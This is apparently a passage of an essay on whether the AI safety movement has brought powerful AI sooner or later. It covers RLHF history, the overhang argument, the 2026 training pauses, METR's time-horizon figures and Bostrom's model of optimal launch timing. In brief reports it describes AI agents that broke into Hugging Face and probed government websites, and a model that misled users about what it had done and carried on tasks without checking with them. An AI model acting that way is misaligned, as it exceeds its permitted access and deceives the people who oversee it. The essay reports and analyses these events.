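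RLHF on language models also gave OpenAI's safety researchers a reason to want more capable models, since there is little point in rating the answers of a model that can barely hold a conversation. Dario Amodei, who led the scaling up of GPT-2 and then GPT-3, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving told Sebastian Mallaby that his team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo takes both quotations from Hao's and Mallaby's books. He believes that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, and he reports that Christiano did not support scaling up GPT-2.

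Irving brought the same interest to DeepMind, whose leaders had expected to reach human-level AI through agents in simulated worlds and had paid little attention to language models. In 2020 he and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo remembers people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. He finds it hard to believe this was their real reason, because anyone that afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to add it to language models.

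The scaling-laws paper is weaker evidence against Amodei. It showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power, data and size, and Ngo thinks it did a lot to persuade academics that human-level AI was plausible. Ngo first cited it as a paper Amodei should have withheld. Readers replied that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo was puzzled that a team's leader could lose that argument, but he withdrew the claim. Ngo gives no safety reason for publishing the paper, and says he is unsure what to infer from it because he generally favours scientific openness.

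Ngo's broader complaint is that many steps came to separate the work from its purpose. Christiano's early theory was about alignment itself. His work on RLHF was meant to enable more such research, and Amodei's bigger models were meant to enable the RLHF work. People could call each step good for alignment, but the last one was very close to what someone who only wanted more powerful AI would have chosen. In messages from 2022 that he later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka had likewise called a lot of alignment research "very suspiciously indistinguishable from capabilities research" and suspected that people liked getting credit for doing both at once.

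But Ngo does not say that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thinks he cannot judge that reliably. He is confident only that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not have great power. A reader also pointed out to him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of OpenAI, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. Another reader added that Yudkowsky mainly liked the team's effort to measure how the method breaks down under too much pressure.

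### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. In the discussion below it, he said that the chatbot's effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He said it succeeded because it talked directly to ordinary users, anyone could easily try it, and the public had not noticed how far language models had already come.

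Ngo thinks this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results. He quotes the company's announcement that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, and adds that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. If he is right about the fine-tuning, the result would be strong evidence against Christiano's view, because a much smaller model trained with RLHF would have beaten one that had learned by imitation.

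Ngo's addition is a mistake. The 175-billion-parameter model that lost to the small InstructGPT was plain GPT-3, with no fine-tuning on human data. The confusion probably comes from a chart in which Ouyang and colleagues use a supervised model of the same size as the baseline for comparing all their models. The result therefore shows what human demonstrations and RLHF achieved together. It doesn't show how much RLHF added to imitation, which is what Ngo and Christiano disagree about.

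The paper's comparison of InstructGPT with the supervised model is more useful. At the full size of 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, when 50% would have meant no difference. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Ngo that the published results overstate InstructGPT's advantage because it was trained to suit the people who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this by hiring a separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. So RLHF probably improved the answers by a fair margin, though by much less than Ngo's version of the comparison implies.

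People who had used the models before ChatGPT disagreed about how noticeable a difference RLHF made. OpenAI had released text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating answers that reviewers had rated highly, and then text-davinci-003, which used full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. A commenter who worked with OpenAI's models most days agreed, and said the big improvement had come earlier, between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. But another commenter had tried several conversations with text-davinci-002, found them unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out.

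Oliver Habryka gave the main reply to Christiano. He at first called RLHF almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which was an overstatement because OpenAI had also improved the underlying model. His better argument was that RLHF makes it easier to stop a chatbot from saying embarrassing things, which he thought had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was hostile to some of its users. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had just done the training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a Google chatbot that did not use RLHF either.

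One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve a model's good answers only modestly but do more to reduce how often it gives bad ones. This would explain why users saw little change in ordinary tasks while Habryka saw a large commercial effect, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people has to care about its worst answers.

Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had expected RLHF to fail but later said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". However, Hassabis was comparing RLHF with "raw networks", so his remark has the same limitation as the InstructGPT result.

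### Days, weeks or months

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano thought this absurd until he learned that Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including what large companies spent internally. That made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept.

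They still disagreed about how much the money sped up AI. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, mostly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go to human-level AI more directly than most AI investment does. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which by his figures would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano later added a footnote guessing that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

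These are guesses by two people who had argued about RLHF for years, most of them made within weeks of the launch. They could be too low, since nobody then knew how large the AI boom would become, or too high, since GPT-4 was already on its way and Christiano thought it would have drawn the public's attention anyway. An estimate in weeks also leaves out Habryka's worry that Microsoft and Google were less careful than the existing AI companies, and that rules would be harder to pass with both of them fully committed to the race.

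### Evaluations, interpretability and automated research

The kinds of safety research developed since InstructGPT may have the same problem. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, so that companies and governments get some warning of dangerous abilities. They also show a developer where its model falls short and how it compares with its rivals, which gives engineers targets. Christiano went on to start ARC Evals, now METR, to do this kind of testing, and people raise the same objection to this work as to his work on RLHF.

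One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, said in a comment on Ngo's history that about half the benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with general ability. A company could raise its score on one of those just by building a more capable model. This suggests that some apparent progress in safety would have happened without any safety research, though it does not show that the benchmarks sped up AI.

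Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, looks less like product development. Ngo praises some of Anthropic's early work on it as real science. The risk depends partly on how researchers judge their results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes an approach that keeps the tools of interpretability but judges a project by whether a chosen measure of the model's performance improves. The work is plainly about safety if that measure is how often a model lies, but the same tools become a way to improve a product if it is how well the model writes code. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise advanced AI, defends practical tests, arguing that they show which insights are real. He has a point, since many interpretability researchers think their field is full of illusory progress. But I know of no example from interpretability as clear as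 ChatGPT, and the case against it is mostly a warning about where it might lead.

The worry is stronger for automated alignment research, which means using AI systems to do the work of alignment researchers. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists this among the strategies most likely to repeat old mistakes, because a model good at designing and running alignment experiments will probably be good at capabilities experiments too. Ngo is also wary of Marks's own field. Developers can easily train a model on mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but they struggle with tasks that are hard to grade. A better way of grading those tasks, even if developed for safety, would provide training data for the next model.

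Safety researchers have sometimes withheld useful ideas. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's group in Prague discussed several ways to get more out of language models, including giving them space to write out their reasoning, but chose not to publish them. Ngo says that the independent researcher Janus knew about a similar technique more than a year before it became common and did not spread it widely. Kulveit complains that nobody gets credit for this sort of restraint, and that his group had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Withholding ideas also makes the movement's record look worse than it is, because people can see only the ideas that safety researchers published. But other people found these particular ideas anyway, so holding them back may not have gained much time.

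### Substitutes and safety gains

Safety research did more harm than good in this way only if it sped up AI a lot, few other people would soon have done the same work, and its safety benefits were too small to make up for the speedup.

Christiano thinks there were plenty of substitutes for RLHF. He expects that Schulman, an expert in reinforcement learning who wanted to make useful things, would have built something equally good. Much of the underlying technology also came from people with no special interest in safety. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI showed how to train it on large amounts of text. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stopped if someone had made a strong case that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. He also noted that no other company focused on capabilities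 had set up RLHF before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which largely consisted of former OpenAI staff.

I think Habryka's point matters more for the movement than for any one person in it. If Christiano had never worked on RLHF, then Irving, Schulman or Jan Leike (who was working on similar ideas at DeepMind) might have produced it a little later, so Christiano's own effect may well be small. But all of them were concerned about safety to some degree. Each could truthfully say that someone else would have done the work, yet without any of them it might have taken much longer. ChatGPT's closest substitutes also came from people worried about AI. Anthropic reportedly had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of speeding up the race, and DeepMind had Sparrow.

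If other people would have done the same work anyway, it did less good as well as less harm. A reader told Christiano that, in that case, his work on RLHF had done no good either. Christiano replied that when and how people do things matters. He argues that having RLHF early let researchers study its failures and start on better methods sooner, and that it left less of an overhang, meaning unused ideas that could cause a sudden jump in AI ability later. Ngo objects that the better methods mostly never arrived. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising advanced AI, and says neither got far.

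Marks sees larger gains. He thinks today's AI systems could cause a great deal of havoc, and that their own restraint is the main reason they mostly don't. He also thinks people can read a rough version of the systems' reasoning in plain language. He believes building AI from language models made both the restraint and the readable reasoning more likely. He accepts that almost any progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults, so he does not think a commercial benefit alone counts against a piece of safety research.

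Another commenter disputed Marks's comparison with equally powerful models that behave worse, arguing that courts or regulators would soon have stopped companies from selling them. Without the alignment work, companies might have had less money to build the next generation, and AI might now be less powerful. On the other hand, a company that wanted to sell its model would have had strong reason to fix the faults itself. Safety researchers who fixed them early would then have gained little, and could have spent the time on problems that no customer would pay to solve.

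Marks told Ngo that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and that if those choices had made things worse, he should change his own work. He asked for a more careful account of the benefits before deciding. Ngo replied that this would require assessing counterfactuals that he does not think anyone can assess reliably.

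## Has the movement made powerful AI arrive sooner or later?

Ngo may be right that nobody can judge these counterfactuals reliably. But anyone making the case against the AI safety movement has to make some judgement of them, because two of the main complaints conflict. Internal critics say the movement sped AI up, while accelerationists say it slows AI down. Both groups can be right about particular events, since the same people might speed AI up in 2019 and slow it down in 2026, but they cannot both be right about the overall effect on when powerful AI arrives.

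So far, the movement's internal critics have the stronger argument. The movement has probably brought powerful AI closer, perhaps by about a year, and its attempts to slow AI down had very little effect before the summer of 2026. The one-year estimate is uncertain because it depends on how soon others would have done what DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### How much time does one company save?

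In an invented example, a company founded by people worried about AI reaches a milestone in 2025. Without the company, a rival would have reached it in 2026, so the company has brought AI forward by one year. But experts had overlooked the rival and expected the milestone in 2028, so people credit or blame the company for bringing AI forward by three years.

The answer changes if the company or the movement helped the rival. If the rival hurried only because it saw the company pulling ahead, and would otherwise have reached the milestone in 2027, the gain is two years. If the movement helped to found the rival as well as the company, removing the movement removes both firms, the milestone slips to 2028, and the gain is the full three years. Someone who removed the firms one at a time would miss this, finding a gain of one year for the company and none for the rival.

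Anthropic's defenders can say that OpenAI would have built the same systems a few months later, and OpenAI's defenders can say the same of DeepMind. Each may be correct, but judging the whole movement's effect requires imagining all three companies absent or weaker at once. Progress would then have depended on Google's other researchers, firms such as Meta, and the falling cost of computing.

### Google, cheaper chips and rival firms

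Google is the most plausible substitute. It invented the transformer, built LaMDA, and in April 2022 announced PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3. Google did this work outside DeepMind, so it might have happened without any of the three companies. But PaLM came two years after OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 how much a language model gains from size, and nobody knows whether Google would have spent the money without that demonstration.

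Google's later record is similarly ambiguous. *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter from December 2025, notes that Google declared a "code red" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Three years later OpenAI declared its own, because Google's Gemini 3 was beating GPT-5 on important benchmarks, helped by chips that Google designs itself. Google plainly had the people and the computers, but before ChatGPT it seems to have lacked a reason to hurry.

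DeepMind's early history suggests that money and talent might not have been enough to make a company pursue language models. According to *What just happened?*, DeepMind's leaders neglected them partly because they thought an AI would need a body, even a virtual one. Hassabis also doubted that a machine could learn much from language without contact with the physical world. Mallaby's book, which Ngo quotes, credits Geoffrey Irving with changing DeepMind's approach. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to catch up. If a rich laboratory set up to build human-level AI could overlook language models for that long, an ordinary technology company might have overlooked them for longer.

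Karen Hao draws the strongest conclusion from this sort of evidence, writing in *Empire of AI* that the race to build enormous models could only have begun at OpenAI. Ngo, himself a critic of the company, thinks she is wrong about language models because she ignores Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. An experiment that costs $10 million today would cost $2.5 million in five years and about $600,000 in ten. At some point a university group, or a curious engineer at Facebook, could try it without persuading anyone to risk a large sum. Cheaper computing therefore limits how long language models could have stayed small, although that limit might be many years.

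Rival firms are much closer together now. Dario Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If one of the leaders shut down today, frontier AI might be delayed by a few months.

These gaps are a poor guide to what would have happened without the three companies. The followers could see which approach worked, read some of the research, and point to a competitor when they asked for money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic still encourages its competitors to race to superintelligence by doing so itself, even though it hopes that good practices will spread to them in a "race to the top". Even xAI, one of the newer rivals, belongs to a founder of OpenAI.

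Without the three companies, their researchers would have worked elsewhere, and Google or Meta might have hired them and moved faster. But Google would also have had nobody to chase, so it seems more likely to have bet heavily on language models a year or two later than on the same schedule.

### The overhang defence

Some safety researchers accept that they sped up AI but say this made it safer by reducing the overhang, which can consist of unused chips, money or ideas.

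In one hypothetical scenario, companies spend $10 million on their largest training run in 2020, $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2026. In another, nobody spends more than $10 million until 2028, when one company realises the value of larger runs and goes straight to $1 billion. In the second scenario, people have two extra years before the most powerful system arrives, but nobody builds the $100 million system, which might have shown them what could go wrong while the stakes were lower.

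Paul Christiano, quoted in *What just happened?*, compares a period of unusually low investment to "dry tinder", because money will rush in once the rewards are obvious. He would much prefer the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because several companies could soon afford to spend ten times $1 billion but would find it harder to spend ten times $10 billion.

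Ngo objects that people can use the same argument to excuse speeding up almost anything. Someone who wants to work on better algorithms can say that a shortage of chips will limit progress anyway, and someone who wants to invest in chips can say the same about algorithms. Each assumes that some other constraint will hold, but safety-minded people have found reasons to loosen most of the constraints, including the difficulty of getting American visas for AI researchers. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limit on progress is always something that safety people haven't started working on yet.

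Ngo's best example is Sam Altman. Around 2022 or 2023, Altman told him that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo took this seriously until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more computing power. The plan suggests that Altman was not guided by the overhang argument, though it does not refute the argument.

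The defence holds only if at least one important resource grows independently of how hard people push AI. Chips are the usual candidate, since factories take years to build. But AI companies now pay for many of those factories. Ngo cites figures that put AI investment at 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Spending on that scale makes more chips available to later developers, so the race can increase the stock of computing power it was supposed to use up.

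Another difficulty is that AI systems might soon improve themselves through better software, without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but he notes that many safety researchers, including Christiano, take it seriously. If it happens, a limited supply of chips would give little protection, and past work that brought such systems closer would have been more dangerous than its defenders thought.

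The overhang defence therefore works better for the years before ChatGPT than for the years since. Much of the demand for faster chips used to come from video games and ordinary data centres, so chips would have kept improving while language models stayed small. It is hard to say the same now. The argument is also hard to test, because a defender can always imagine a world in which the delay ended worse. It concerns how sharp the change will be, and anyone who uses it to defend the movement has already conceded that the movement made AI arrive sooner.

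### The pause letter and SB 1047

The movement has also tried to slow AI down. An attempt delays AI only if somebody trains or releases a model later than they otherwise would have. By that standard, the two most famous attempts achieved very little.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Musk. None of the leading companies announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but only to correct a claim in an early version of the letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Musk launched xAI that summer.

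The letter may still have had an effect by making it more respectable to worry about AI in public. But people had asked the industry to slow down for years before companies did so. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) links the recent rise in pressure to AI systems that appeared to evade human instructions, and those incidents seem to have influenced the companies more than the letter did.

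The researcher Carl Shulman has a different worry about early pauses. He thinks a pause would do more good later, when AI is more powerful, and that a voluntary pause now could use up the chance of having one then. Ngo quotes this argument but does not much like it. Nobody paused in 2023, so Shulman's argument hasn't been tested, and at most some of the signatories lost a little credibility.

SB 1047, a California bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener, got further. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, so it never delayed a model.

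Even if Newsom had signed it, the bill might not have slowed AI much. It would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but it set no general limit on the pace of development, and developers would have been the first to judge the risk. Its opponents thought that fear of lawsuits would discourage development, and they may have been right. But accelerationists succeeded in stopping the bill, so any delay it might have caused never happened and shouldn't be counted in the movement's record.

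Anthropic reportedly held back its chatbot before ChatGPT came out, but the public had to wait a few months at most because OpenAI then launched its own. When competitors can release similar products, one company's decision to slow down or speed up has less effect on when the technology arrives.

### What the companies held back in 2026

Companies started to delay training in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. The company said it had "temporarily slowed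 the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories wrote that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone.

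But the statement asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI in case this ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). It did not ask any company to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz strongly endorses the request but says it would not change the pace of development now. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI's pause that summer, so the statement does not deserve the credit for it.

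Amodei went further in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

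Amodei hoped that coordinating to slow down might gain "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment. He said that this pacing did not mean halting training.

TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed the essay within hours. But Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model delays customers' access to it, but may not delay the next model at all if the company's own researchers are using the withheld one to build it.

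Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models that month, for the second time in three months, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later it cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued tasks without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models from the same base. So the training halt may have slowed progress at the frontier, while the cancellation mostly withheld one finished product.

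Anthropic's delay is the clearest case. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports his statement that no security incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Mathur notes that the company is moving more than 100 additional staff, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. The reassignment could slow that research more than the wait does, though some of those staff may make the company's methods more reliable and its next model easier to sell.

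Amodei's other November ideas remain proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists a possible legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, and government power to block models judged unsafe. Some safety experts and left-wing members of Congress think these measures are much too weak. Donald Trump, by contrast, said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there.

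It is hard to say how much of the 2026 delay the movement caused. Any company whose software had just broken into another firm would have had legal and commercial reasons to pause and investigate. Anthropic had commercial reasons too. After the September essay, an analyst told TheWrap that investors in the company's coming share sale were paying partly for its reputation for safety.

But the movement had helped prepare the companies for this. OpenAI was acting partly on early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. Such frameworks grew out of worry about catastrophic risk. Transluce, an outside evaluator, found signs that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a government website. Without people who had spent years thinking about what to measure and when to stop, the companies might have fixed the particular fault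 and carried on.

### What METR's figure can and cannot tell

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, introduced a measure called the time horizon, which can be used to track the current pace of AI progress. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, tested AI models on the same tasks, and found the length of task that each model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

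In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The yearly growth is

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

so the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. METR's older estimate, a doubling every seven months, works out at a little over threefold. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated a rate of about tenfold early in 2026, and its author expected growth to slow down again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. By November it had not slowed.

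At this pace, the time horizon rises by about 30% in six weeks and by roughly half to three-quarters in 60 to 90 days. A company that waits that long gives up real progress, but the frontier would be set back by that much only if the whole industry waited.

We still can't tell from METR's figure whether the movement sped AI up. If every AI advance had happened exactly a year later, the best models on any given day would have a time horizon about a tenth as long, but they would improve at the same rate, so METR would still measure a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the movement's main effect was to start the race a year early, we could not detect that from the doubling time.

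A change in the rate would be almost as hard to interpret. Growth sped up after 2024, and a critic could blame companies that the movement helped to create. A defender could reply that growth would have been even faster without those companies' caution, or that a later start would have led to faster growth because of the overhang. The latest delays are too recent to have affected November's results much, since Anthropic's postponed model would not have been ready by then anyway.

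### A rough estimate

Any estimate of the movement's effect on the date is a guess, but an example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose that today's systems would have arrived two years later without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that there is an even chance that these three companies, or very similar ones, would have existed without the movement. Under these assumptions, the movement brought AI forward by one year on average.

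The movement has also caused some delays. Anthropic has postponed a training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's halts may have set it back a month or two. Their rivals will have made up some of that time, so the frontier as a whole has perhaps lost about a month, and the movement is responsible for only part of that. On these numbers, even after these delays, AI is arriving about 11 months sooner than it would have without the movement.

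The result depends heavily on how much the companies mattered. If Google and others would have caught up within six months, and there is only a one-in-four chance that the movement made the difference, the average acceleration falls to about six weeks. That is close enough to the recent delays that the movement could have either sped AI up or slowed it down overall. So someone who thinks it has slowed AI down needs to believe that other developers were very close behind the three companies, that the movement deterred many people who would have built AI, or that the delays of 2026 were larger than they look.

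Efforts to slow AI may also become more effective. An industry-wide slowdown that gained the year or two Amodei hopes for would cancel most or all of the acceleration in the first estimate. His competitors would have to hold back at the same time, and ensuring that they did would probably take a law or an agreement. As of early December 2026, his competitors have endorsed the idea, but only a few training runs and one release have been delayed.

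## Would slowing AI cost more lives than it saves?

If the AI safety movement has brought powerful AI forward by about a year, its internal critics have reason to be angry and accelerationists to be grateful. But few accelerationists are grateful, because they are mostly thinking about the pauses and laws the movement wants now. They believe that delaying AI means delaying cures for the diseases that kill most people.

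Slowing AI could cost more lives than it saves even if AI is dangerous. The most careful version of this argument comes from Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did a lot to spread worry about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he calculates which launch date would give people alive today the longest lives. His opening figures support the accelerationists, but his model favours waiting for years if AI is very dangerous and researchers are steadily making it safer. The best delay is much longer if future generations count even a little.

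### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists may expect the benefits of AI to outweigh its risks, or simply think that delay is harmful in itself. Their best-known advocate is Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm a16z, who published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. Andreessen and Casado (2023) present its main claims in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*: that AI can improve everything people care about, that it won't destroy the world, and that the free market should decide its future.

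Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October. In it, he claims that AI can save lives "if we let it", because medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together (quoted in Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). He also says that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

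Another Fortune (2023) article asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. On the first question, the 2023 pause letter could have slowed such work without singling it out, because it covered the most powerful systems whatever their use, and a general-purpose model that writes code may also help to design drugs. The second question is harder for Andreessen, who can ignore those lives only because he thinks AI won't destroy the world. Anyone who agrees with him can conclude without further calculation that delay loses lives and saves hardly any.

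The argument that slowing AI costs lives doesn't need the accusation of "murder". In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one accelerationist compared a government that blocks AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Another reader answered that slower medical progress withholds a benefit, and that most people would blame the disease for the death. Their disagreement matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether the movement has left the world worse off, because the patient dies in both cases. The accelerationist also admitted that his case depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

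About 170,000 people die every day, or some 5 million a month. Multiplying that figure by the length of a delay gives the number of lives lost to the delay only if the AI at the end of it would stop nearly all deaths at once. Bostrom assumes something close to this in his model, which also includes the chance that the AI kills everyone.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom still thinks AI could be dangerous, but he objects to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home unharmed. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to surgery that might kill the patient at once or give them many more healthy years. Without surgery, the patient is unlikely to die on any given day, but the risk adds up.

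In his first calculation, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

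If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Even with a 96% chance of universal death, the average comes to 56 years, which is more than 40.

The result holds under some changes to the assumptions but not others. If the treatments took 20 years to arrive after a successful launch, the limit would fall only to about 95%. If only a tenth of people received them, it would be 77%. But if superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, perhaps because ageing proved hard to stop, the limit would be 33%. And if only 3,000 billionaires got the treatments, a possibility one reader raised, the average gain would be about four hours per person and almost no risk would be worth taking.

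Average life expectancy is also a strange thing to maximise. Another reader pointed out that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's footnote allows this reading, since x can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. He replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. He also thought there might be other reasons to object to killing a random part of the population, such as the extreme inequality between victims and survivors.

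For anyone who cares about the future, though, the reader's bargain is better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild. So if the bargain is monstrous, it is hard to defend taking that risk on the basis of its average outcome.

### How long to wait

Developers can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom next models how long it is worth waiting, given that people keep dying in the meantime.

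Suppose that a launch today would carry a risk p of killing everyone, and that safety work makes this risk fall at a rate λ. Each year before the launch, a share m0 of people die from ordinary causes. After a successful launch the share is m1, so people then live for another 1/m1 years on average. Waiting slightly longer has three effects, given here as yearly rates:

- The risk falls by λp, which adds λp/m1 years to the average life.
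- People who survive enjoy the extra year of ordinary life, which adds 1.
- A share m0 of people die before the launch. Each loses the chance of a very long life, worth (1 − p)/m1 years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss:

λp/m1 + 1 > m0(1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (m0 − m1)/(λ + m0)

So the best policy is to launch once the risk has fallen to that threshold. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 9.5 years to fall that far.

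Bostrom reaches the same rule in an appendix. He writes average life expectancy as a function of the launch date t,

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−λt))/m1

where p0 is the risk at the start. The first part is the life people can expect before the launch, and the second is the life they can expect after it if they survive that long and the launch goes well. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best waiting time of

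t = (1/λ) × ln[p0(m0 + λ)/(m0 − m1)]

The results table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 9.4 years for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. This is slightly below 9.5 because a fall of exactly 10% a year means a λ of about 0.105, which lowers the threshold to 18.6%. A reader who rebuilt the table found one misprint. The wait for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year is printed as 14.3 years but should be 31.4.

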